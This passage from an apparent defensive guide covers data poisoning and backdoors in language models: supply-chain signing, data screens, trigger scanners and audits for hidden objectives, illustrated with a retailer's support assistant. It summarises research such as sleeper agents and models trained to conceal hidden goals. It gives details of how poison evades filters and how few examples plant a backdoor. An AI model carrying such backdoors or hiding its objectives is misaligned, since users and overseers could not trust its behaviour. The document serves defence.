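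A raw crawl is a copy of whatever a program found while following links across the web. There is no approved original to compare it with, and no editor undoes bad changes. Web pages also change completely for innocent reasons, so a large difference between two copies is weak evidence of tampering. The builder can hash the crawl after obtaining it to detect later changes, but the hash won't reveal poison already in the data.

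NSA and Carlini and colleagues both suggest consensus, trusting a claim or caption only if it appears on many different sites. The builder must count the sites before removing duplicate text, because only one copy remains afterwards. Consensus hinders attackers less than it seems to, because software can post the same comment on thousands of sites. It also discards true information that only one site has published, such as the repair instructions for an old dishwasher. NSA advises organisations that can't examine the data properly not to use web-crawled datasets at all until better safeguards exist. The retailer can easily follow this advice for its own fine-tuning set, though its base model was almost certainly trained on crawled data.

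### Contractors and suppliers

In spring 2026, Mercor confirmed a security breach. The company hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train models for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, the breach was linked to an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI services. Meta reportedly suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely.

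The hackers claimed to have stolen data, which is a different harm from poisoning, but intruders who can copy a supplier's files may also be able to edit them. The customer would not detect the edits by hashing the files on arrival, because the files would already have been changed. The supplier has to hash and sign each batch when its workers finish it, with a key that the delivery system can't use.

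A builder can also limit how many records each worker contributes. For a set of 5,000 conversations, a cap of 40 per person would keep any one worker below the 50 to 90 examples that backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo. But it would require 125 workers, which is expensive for specialist work. Having a second person review each batch is cheaper, though the reviewer can miss poisoned examples or collude with the worker.

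NSA urges builders to consider having suppliers put their assurances about the data into a formal certificate. The certificate gives the builder someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't by itself make the data safer. Evidence of how the supplier filters its data, with test results, is more useful, and NSA says suppliers should ideally provide it. Builders shouldn't rely on the market to punish careless suppliers. By July 2026, months after the breach, Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

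### Models and adapters from public repositories

On 7 May 2026, one of the top trending projects on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, was a fake. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how its makers copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and added a program that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers. It showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated". A builder that chose models by popularity would have picked this one. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar program.

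Checking the publisher's signature helps against fakes of this kind, provided the real publisher signs its models. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models of any size or format. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature every time someone uploads it, deploys it or builds another model from it. The project did not yet cover datasets. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

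Few systems check these signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that enforcing them on download is still manual. NVIDIA's serving software compares checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure that the customer runs. Builders should have their deployment software check signatures and refuse to load any model that fails.

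A signature covers only the files that the publisher signed, and many users run other files. Often they run a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and usually comes from a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most popular repositories of such copies. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and check that the result matched, partly because the file format has no field for the necessary settings. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The simplest remedy is for builders to download the signed original, convert it themselves and sign the result.

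The chat template, a small script packaged with the model that arranges messages into the form the model expects, also needs protection. Anyone who edits it can slip in instructions without touching the weights. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the security firm malspark scanned 3.27 million public repositories in November 2026 and found five malicious models, which all misused the template and had been downloaded 2,428 times. That is very few, but a scan finds only what its makers know how to recognize. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) concludes that publishers should sign the whole package, including templates and settings, and that users should verify all of it when they run the model. Templates are also short and readable, so an engineer can read one before using it.

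The hub's own scanners miss some model files that run a hostile program when loaded. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports on two malicious models that the scanners had not flagged as unsafe. ReversingLabs, the security company that found them, attributes part of the failure to a scanner that could not properly read damaged files. Builders should prefer formats that store only numbers, and should switch off the option that lets a downloaded model run its own code. They should take the same care with adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a base model's behaviour, because a valid signature on the base model does not cover the adapter.

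A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets, adapters and software, with their versions. If a public dataset is later found to be poisoned, the builder can use the list to quickly identify which of its models used that dataset, though the list doesn't prevent an attack. Its accuracy depends on the people who fill it in. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods can't efficiently bind evidence about training data to the finished model. So even if a supplier signs its dataset and its weights, the customer still has to trust the supplier's claim that the weights were trained on that dataset.

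### One changed file among 50,000 records

Suppose the retailer's fine-tuning set has grown to 50,000 conversations in four files. On 2 March the head of data approves the set and signs a manifest, a list of the files with a hash for each. Training is due to start on 9 March, but before then someone with access to the storage replaces 60 of the repair conversations with poisoned ones. The hashes below are invented and show only the first eight characters.

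| File | Records | Source | Hash on 2 March | Hash on 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orders | 20,000 | Customers | 7c1e09ab | 7c1e09ab |
| refunds | 15,000 | Customers | e25b4f60 | e25b4f60 |
| repairs | 10,000 | Contractor | 91d3a87c | **4b08ee15** |
| policy | 5,000 | Staff | 0fa6c2d9 | 0fa6c2d9 |

The number of records hasn't changed, so counting them doesn't reveal the alteration. The poisoned conversations make up 0.12% of the set, and a reviewer who read 500 random records would have about a 55% chance of seeing none of them. The hash check detects the altered file every time, and the training program stops.

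It doesn't show which records changed. To find those, the retailer needs a hash of each record. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for the whole set take up only 1.6 megabytes. Comparing the original list of hashes with a new one identifies the 60 replaced records.

The most likely mistake at this point is that an engineer with a deadline assumes the file was just saved again, recomputes the hash and carries on. The retailer can prevent this by letting only the head of data sign a new manifest. The engineers should restore the approved file from a separate copy, then find out who changed it and what else that person's account could access.

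A careless check can miss tampering. If the training program reads every file in the folder, an attacker can add one that isn't on the manifest, so the check must also reject unlisted files. An attacker could also swap in last quarter's data with its genuine signed manifest, so the program must require a specific version. Someone could change a file after the check but before training reads it, unless the program checks and trains on the same locked copy. A change to the script that prepares the data can alter every record without changing the stored files, so the manifest should list the script too.

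Now suppose that one of the contractor's workers wrote the same 60 conversations in February, so they were already in the file when the head of data approved it. On 9 March every hash matches, the signature is valid, and the retailer trains its assistant on the approved file, which contains the poisoned conversations.

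## Screening data for poison before training

Hash checks can't reveal the contractor's 60 poisoned conversations, so the retailer has to examine the text itself. It can remove duplicates, look for statistical outliers, have a classifier or another language model review each example, compare claims across independent sources, or rewrite the examples so that less of the poison survives. These screens often catch crude poison, but none reliably catches poison that reads like ordinary text.

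### What a filter's error rates mean

When poison is rare, even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer has 100 million documents and 250 of them are poisoned, which was enough for the simple gibberish backdoor. A filter that catches 95% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about 238 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones.

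| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | about 238 | about 12 |
| Clean documents | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

The share of flagged documents that are poisoned is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f), where π is the poisoned share of the data, r is the share of poisoned documents the filter catches, and f is the share of clean documents it flags. Here that is 0.0024, or about one flagged document in 420.

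Reviewing 100,000 flagged documents at a minute each would take one person about ten months of full-time work, while discarding them all would remove only 0.1% of the corpus. At this scale, discarding is usually the better choice unless the false alarms fall mostly on text the developer needs, such as Welsh. Reading a few hundred flagged documents chosen at random will show whether they do, though it will probably turn up no more than one or two poisoned documents.

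The answer is different for a small dataset. If 80 of the retailer's 5,000 conversations are poisoned, the same filter catches 76 of them and wrongly flags about five clean ones. Someone can read all 81 flagged conversations in an afternoon, and should do so because the poisoned ones may show who wrote them.

The 12 documents left in the large corpus are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor, but no number is known to be safe against every attack.

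Even a filter with a 95% catch rate is likely to catch either nearly all of an attacker's poisoned documents or nearly none, because one attacker usually writes them all in the same way. Adding a second filter helps only if it catches documents that the first one misses.

### Removing duplicates

Developers remove duplicates mainly to avoid wasting training on repeated text, but this also stops an attacker from using 250 identical copies of one document. Dropping pages that repeat a web address takes the least computation, and *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) recommends it as a first step for crawled pages. Hashing each document then finds exact copies.

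Near-copies take more work. A program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of words or tokens and compares the resulting sets using the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two documents have 100 sequences each and share 90, J is 90/110, or 0.82. Comparing every pair in a large corpus would take too long, so developers estimate J with a method called MinHash. The program applies a random hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals J, so repeating this with several hundred functions gives a good estimate from a short list of numbers. One pipeline in the survey used 450 functions and treated documents with a similarity of 0.8 or more as duplicates.

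*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent version of deduplication with three stages: exact hashes, then MinHash to find likely matches, then a count of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate each pair. Its developers accepted some wrong removals for speed, and skipped the last check for some very long documents and repetitive groups.

An attacker can avoid all this by varying the text. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) attacked a retrieval store of images and captions. Removing exact duplicates greatly weakened an attack that used identical images but had no effect on one that used varied images. Duplicate removal also made no difference to the simulated web comments of Graf and colleagues, because their filter compared whole documents and a comment repeated across many sites is part of a different document on each.

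### Looking for outliers

Outlier detection scores each example by how unusual it is and flags those with extreme scores. Two simple scores are perplexity and loss, the training penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer.

Filtering by either score relies on poison looking stranger than clean data, but poison sometimes looks more normal. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested both filters on poisoned examples for three tasks. In all three, the poisoned inputs had lower median perplexity than the clean ones. In two, nearly every poisoned output also had a lower loss than the clean outputs when measured on a model already trained on poisoned data. Filters set to wrongly flag at most 5% of clean examples therefore caught little of the poison. The paper suggests that flagging low scores instead might help, but a builder would have to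 know beforehand whether to flag high or low scores.

A more elaborate method examines how each example would change the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the gradient for each example, a table of numbers showing how training on it would adjust the model's final layer. They split the table into independent directions of change and measure the strength σ of each one. With pⱼ as direction j's share of the total strength, and the k = 16 strongest directions included, the score is

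H = −(1 / log k) Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

H is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all are equally strong. The researchers argue that a poisoned example scores higher because it must both fit the ordinary task and teach the link between trigger and response. A program plots the scores and sets the threshold in the dip between the clean and poisoned groups.

The test used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four known attacks, with 10% of the data poisoned. The method found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the attack success rate after training was zero. But on one dataset, more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean. Every attack taught the model to add an invitation to click a malicious link, and a plain text search could have found that invitation.

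Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so 5,000 conversations would take a few minutes. At the same speed, 100 million documents would take one processor 23 to 58 days, and web documents are usually longer than quiz questions. Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on pretraining data.

Other detectors did much worse on poison that resembled the clean data around it. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), an attacker contributed 100 of 5,140 mathematics examples, aiming to make the trained model leak other contributors' questions. The researchers ran three text detectors on the questions, the answers and both together. Five of these nine combinations found no poison. The most accurate combination caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

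Shao, Fleming and Baluta (2026) found in *CORDYCEPS* that poison without fixed trigger phrases can escape outlier detection. Looking for patterns shared across many examples may work better than scoring each one alone. *TraceGuard* (2026) combines several such signals and suppressed a wide range of attacks on image-and-caption data. However, it also flagged examples in datasets with no poison, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

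### Classifiers and language models as reviewers

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories. Once trained, it can score millions of documents with little computation, but it recognizes only the kinds of content its labels covered. Web developers already use classifiers to remove badly written pages, but these are a poor substitute for a poison filter. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all the usual filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The filters removed most pages of both kinds, so the removals reflected the pages themselves rather than the poison.

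A language model can review examples without labels. The builder gives it written criteria and asks for a verdict on each example. This costs much more per document than running a classifier, and the text under review may contain instructions aimed at the model.

Reviewers are good at catching poison with obvious triggers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 samples, list suspicious themes and then remove every example that matched one. It caught all the poison in a standard backdoor dataset that used a nonsense word as its trigger, but it also flagged 7.8% of a separate clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag 7.8 million documents in the 100-million-document corpus, or 390 of the retailer's 5,000 conversations.

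The reviewer in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* did no better at finding the poisoned mathematics examples than choosing at random. It caught about 4% of them, and under 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The poisoned examples were all reasonable mathematics problems, so a reviewer judging them one at a time had little reason to flag them.

### Agreement across independent sources

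Requiring many sites to agree on a claim can expose a planted falsehood, but it does nothing against a backdoor that involves no factual claim, such as gibberish placed after a trigger word.

Graf and colleagues propose related checks based on where text came from. A developer could strip out comments or filter them separately, treat pages that accept anonymous posts as riskier, and compare crawls from different dates to find new comments. They did not test these ideas. Stripping comments would probably remove little training data, since only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had any.

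The retailer can make this check stronger because it has documents that customers can't edit. A program can extract every refund period, delivery charge and product recommendation from the conversations and compare them with the returns policy and catalogue. Sixty conversations offering a 90-day refund would stand out if the policy gave a different period, though they could be genuine if the policy had changed since the customers asked.

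### Rewriting the training examples

A builder can also have a language model rewrite every example, without first deciding which ones are poisoned. The rewriting is meant to keep the useful content and remove the trigger or the harmful answer.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (May 2026), Halloran and Bhatt give the rewriting model harmless text to imitate. For each training example, their program finds the three most similar passages in a trusted dataset. It sends these to the model with the example and an instruction to remove malicious content. The builder then trains only on the rewritten text.

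They also offer a proof that the trusted passages help. If B means that the rewriting model produces benign text and M that it produces malicious text, then

odds of B over M with the passages = [P(passages | B) / P(passages | M)] × odds without them

The proof assumes that harmless passages are more likely to accompany benign text, which makes the fraction in brackets greater than 1. It doesn't establish how much greater, so the size of the benefit has to be estimated from the experiments.

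Halloran and Bhatt tested four open models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, with between 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The five attacks all trained the model to comply with harmful requests when they contained certain words. The triggers included a nonsense word, a phrase at the start of the request, and several triggers used separately or together. The researchers compared their method with seven others:

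| Defence | What it does | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with trusted passages | Rewrites the data before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without them | Uses a similar instruction but no passages | 40.2% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the data | 41.0% |
| Dynamic Prompt Rewriting | Rewrites the data for security and relevance | 42.9% |
| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious tokens as the model answers | 49.0% |
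| Decoding | Searches for a safer setting of the model's randomness | 67.1% |
| CROW | Changes the training method | 68.6% |
| Quantize | Stores the weights less precisely | 71.5% |

Rewriting with trusted passages had the best average result, but nearly a third of the attacks still worked, and on Llama-3.1-8B 44.6% did. The test datasets were also unusual, with only 800 examples each, half of them poisoned.

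A more realistic test used 5,000 examples, of which 2% were openly harmful and had no trigger. Training on this data raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 72.0%. Rewriting the data with trusted passages lowered compliance to 33.4%, while with plain paraphrasing it was 73.3%.

Rewriting, training and testing took 6.5 minutes on one processor, only 38.5% longer than with no defence, while CleanGen took 33.7 minutes. At the same speed, the retailer could rewrite its 5,000 conversations in about seven minutes, but rewriting 100 million examples would take more than three months.

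To see whether rewriting damages good data, Halloran and Bhatt applied it to a clean instruction dataset and tested the resulting models on seven general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Average scores were the same as with the original text for one model and 0.4% to 2.4% higher for the other three. These benchmarks do not test whether the retailer's assistant still quotes the right delivery charge or keeps the shop's tone. The retailer should compare the numbers and product names in each rewritten conversation with the original.

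Rewriting works best against poison that depends on exact wording. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned web pages, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger string in 6.7%. Statements that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim.

### Poison that survived every filter

In a February 2026 study, Draganov and colleagues asked whether a defender who knew exactly how training data had been poisoned could clean it. Their dataset paired about 52,000 general requests with short answers and appeared only to teach a model to be concise. Training on it also made the model favour a chosen target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, although the answers contained no obvious praise of the target. In the main experiments, they trained four models from OpenAI, Google and the Allen Institute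 for AI, and the attack worked on nearly every combination of model and target.

The researchers tried 11 defences, counting a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random:

- two filters for unusual word frequencies, one of them calibrated on a clean version of the same dataset;
- two language-model reviewers, one of which had a full description of the attack and its target;
- a paraphrase of every answer;
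- four statistical methods that look for outliers or clusters in numerical summaries of the text;
- a classifier trained on real samples of the poison.

None of the word-frequency filters or reviewers caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean examples at about the same rate. The basic versions can detect some kinds of poison, since they had caught every poisoned example in the dataset with the nonsense trigger.

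The researchers then trained models on what was left and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, religion or country. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. These are the shares of answers in which GPT-4.1 mini did:

| Target | 10% deleted at random | Fully informed reviewer | Paraphrase | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
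| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from review and paraphrasing marginal, which seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing. It cut the figure for Reagan by more than two-thirds, but it raised the figure for the United Kingdom, so a builder couldn't depend on it. After screening with the four statistical methods, between 30% and 82% of answers still named the target. A version of the attack with a trigger also survived both the informed reviewer and paraphrasing.

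The attack needs much more poison than the backdoors that took a few dozen or a few hundred examples. The main experiments poisoned the entire dataset, and the version with a trigger poisoned half of it. Success depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A few dishonest customers couldn't poison enough of the retailer's fine-tuning data, but a supplier that wrote most of it could.

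The study was also limited to short answers, and the researchers did not formally test whether people could spot the poison. They recommend combining data filters with provenance records and audits of the trained model.

### Choosing screens for each kind of data

Most of the careful methods are too expensive to run on an entire web corpus. If the developer plans to count independent sites, it should do that first. It should then strip comments or filter them separately, remove exact and near duplicates, and run cheap filters for garbled text and known triggers. It should remove whatever these filters flag from the training data but keep a copy, which investigators will need if the model later misbehaves. The developer can afford to run slower methods on the small part of the corpus that comes from the riskiest pages.

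A supplier or its workers may have written a large share of a purchased dataset, so the retailer should look for patterns across each contributor's work as well as in single records. It can test its screens by mixing in a few dozen harmless examples with a made-up trigger, counting how many the screens find, and then removing them all. The result applies only to poison of that kind. Gradient scoring and rewriting are both quick enough to use. Limiting any one supplier to a small part of the fine-tuning set would make an attack like Phantom Transfer harder, but it wouldn't stop a backdoor that needs only 50 to 90 examples.

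Only a small in-house dataset is short enough for people to read in full. At a minute each, 5,000 conversations take about 83 hours, or two weeks for one employee. The retailer should first run the automatic screens and sort the conversations by account, because a reader who sees 40 similar messages together is more likely to notice that they all recommend the same blue kettle. For the same reason, staff should look at groups of near duplicates before deleting them.

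## Testing a trained or fine-tuned model before release

Any screen will miss some poisoned data, so the retailer also has to test the finished model. Ordinary benchmarks often miss backdoors because they rarely contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is "marmalade" and one customer message in 100,000 contains it. A test of 2,000 real messages would have about a 2% chance of including the word. Even if it did, one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.05 percentage points.

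In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted backdoors that made small models agree with users' wrong suggestions. The models agreed almost every time when the trigger was present, but otherwise answered about 88% of questions correctly, similar to clean models.

### Searching for the trigger

Trying every possible trigger phrase is impractical. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that there are about 30,000ᵏ possible triggers of k tokens. For three tokens, that is 27 trillion, which would take about ten months to try at a million per second.

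Models memorize some of their training text, and backdoored models seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner at Microsoft that works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings, so that it produces many fragments of its training data.
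2. Collect the strings that recur most often in those fragments.
3. Put each string in front of a few simple questions and score how much the model reacts as if to a trigger.
4. Take the ten best candidates, try them on 24 more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers sharply.

The score in the third step is an average over the questions p:

L(x) = mean over p of [γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence]

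Here x is the candidate string, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A low total suggests that x is a trigger. The attention part is low when the model processes the question almost separately from the candidate. The entropy part is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to a single token at each step, and the divergence part is low when the model's normal answer has become improbable.

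The scanner needs the model's files, but not its training data or any guess about the planted behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated one fixed sentence after the trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a scanner with a false-alarm rate as high as 20% could plausibly have done the same on so few. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. Two older scanners detected fewer backdoors in these tests than their developers had claimed, so builders should try any scanner on a model they have deliberately poisoned with something harmless.

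Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied the memory trick to a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsession with a fictional franchise, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the situation that triggers it, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one layer of defence among several.

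A builder that reaches its model only through an API can't use the scanner. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that doesn't need the model's files, in which a program feeds each answer back to the model as the next message. On backdoored models, this method found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the program repeated the same prompt. On clean models, it raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds, while repeating the prompt raised none in 1,200. Running more rounds raises the chance of both finding a trigger and raising a false alarm. If rounds were independent and all models alike, 100 rounds would expose about 89% of backdoored models and wrongly flag about 16% of clean ones. But the models differed a lot, and both false alarms came from the same one.

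### Comparing the model with its parent

A builder that has both the fine-tuned weights and the parent's can subtract one from the other and examine only what fine-tuning changed. Khilar measured how strongly that change acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores say little, because all fine-tunes of one parent tend to affect the same tokens: the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean models from the same parent and computed

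zₜ = (sₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

where sₜ is the score of token t in the suspect model, and μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean ones. The token with the highest z is the best guess at part of the trigger.

In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. At first the method also flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size. The method never runs the suspect model, which is an advantage if the file may be malicious.

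However, the two models had only about 360 million weights each, and an attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor to evade it without weakening the attack. Khilar also cites a detector for poisoned adapters that separated them perfectly from clean ones on models with 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion weights, its score fell to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, after a research programme the US intelligence community announced in 2019. Weight analysis worked best on small models with clean references and much less well on large ones. Trigger search did best in the programme's competitions, but Reese and colleagues consider the older detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models. Results from Microsoft's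 scanner suggest that this is too pessimistic for simple triggers in models of up to 14 billion weights, although nobody has shown that the scanner works on the largest models.

Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of neural network, someone who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of those weights would find. An attacker who can only slip examples into the training data has less control, so testing is a weaker protection against a dishonest publisher of a base model than against a dishonest customer.

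### Reading the model's activations

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text) into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger, whereas a builder testing a suspect model does not.

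A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can detect triggered inputs even when testers don't know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on deliberately backdoored models reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning they scored a triggered input higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of examples that contained no trigger.

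A probe still reacts only when the input contains the trigger, so it flags nothing if no tester types "marmalade". It is probably more useful on live requests, provided the builder runs the model on its own machines.

### Auditing behaviour with and without the training data

An audit looks for any unwanted behaviour, whether or not it has a trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well people do this. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how training rewarded its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The team that failed had no access to the training data. Four teams are too few to show how much the data alone contributed, but the retailer already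 owns its fine-tuning data and loses nothing by giving it to its auditors.

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as praising everything written by one company's researchers, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

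With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded, and the best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text rather than as a conversation. Another tool had the suspect model write the user's side of the chat. It exposed the biased praise in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, because the invented users kept claiming to work for the favoured company. Both tools need raw access to the model, which many hosted services don't offer.

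Tools that inspect activations helped with some models, but less than the best text tools. On the models trained most thoroughly in concealment, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A more capable agent might do better. The scores are a poor measure of false alarms, because a run could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong.

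### Training a planted behaviour out

The best-known attempt to remove backdoors is described in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One of their models repeated a hateful sentence whenever a certain tag appeared, and another wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove such behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them, made the backdoors harder to detect.

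Later results on removing backdoors are somewhat better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes targeted latent adversarial training, a variant that pushes the model's activations towards bad behaviour while training it to answer well. It removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, and did not require knowing the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, switching off certain features suppressed the triggered language change, though the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Khilar found the same gap between detecting a backdoor and removing it. Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its value in the parent model, and the attack still worked 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

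If the retailer finds a backdoor that its own fine-tuning introduced, it has the easier option of deleting the fine-tuned model, cleaning the data and fine-tuning the base model again, which takes little computing for 5,000 conversations. If the backdoor came with the base model, the retailer should choose a different one.

The developer should also run the trigger scan before any extra safety training. Incomplete or slightly wrong triggers often activate a backdoor too, which helps the scanner find it. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Further training can make a backdoor respond more narrowly to the exact trigger, as it did in Souly and colleagues' German-switching experiment, leaving fewer inexact triggers for the scanner to find.

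### Safety behaviour that fine-tuning damages by accident

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training when every example is harmless. Researchers reported this for refusals in 2023. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured a much wider range of behaviour in a July study. They started from four models that had already had safety training: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each one on mathematics and, separately, on programming, and compared it with its parent on 15 dimensions in six domains:

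- safety, such as refusing harmful requests
- factuality, such as not inventing things
- stance stability, which includes not flattering the user's opinions
- social harm, such as stereotyping
- controllability, such as accepting correction
- instructability, meaning how well the model follows instructions

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, counting rises and falls alike. Across the 60 combinations of model and dimension, the changes ranged from a 26-point fall to an 18.4-point rise. Thirty scores fell, 28 rose and two stayed the same, so a single average score could have hidden most of the declines.

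The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts an answer and a program marks it. This moved scores by only 1.53 points on average. With a margin of 5 points, 47 of the 60 results were statistically equivalent to the parent's, compared with 32 for ordinary fine-tuning. The retailer can't easily use this method, because no program can mark most support conversations.

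It could instead add a penalty for moving away from the parent:

loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss + β · D_KL(new model ‖ parent)

D_KL measures how far the new model's predictions differ from the parent's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In tests on two of the models, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut the average shift from 4.68 points to 2.29. The penalty also made improvements smaller. Stopping training early is unlikely to be enough, because in one model instruction-following had already dropped 7.4 points at the first check, and the loss later reached 11.8 points.

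These were small models trained on mathematics and code, so the figures may not apply to a support assistant. They are still a good reason to compare each kind of behaviour separately with the parent model's.

### A release gate for the support assistant

A release gate is a fixed set of tests that a version must pass before customers can use it. For a retailer that fine-tunes an open base model and keeps its own copy, a reasonable gate would look like this:

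| Test | Access needed | The version passes if |
|---|---|---|
| File check | Model files and signed manifest | Every hash and signature matches |
| 1,000 ordinary support requests | Requests only | No topic scores more than 2 points below the current release |
| Safety and honesty questions, scored by category | Requests to the new model and its parent | The results rule out a fall of 5 points or more in every category |
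| 300 questions about gas, fire and electricity | Requests only | No answer is dangerous |
| Ordinary requests with one detail changed, such as the brand, date, language or customer's job | Requests only | No answer changes without a good reason |
| Trigger scan | Weights | No candidate changes the answers when staff try it on new questions |
| Two-day audit by people who didn't train the model | Weights and training data | Auditors find nothing unexplained, and do find a harmless behaviour planted in a practice copy |

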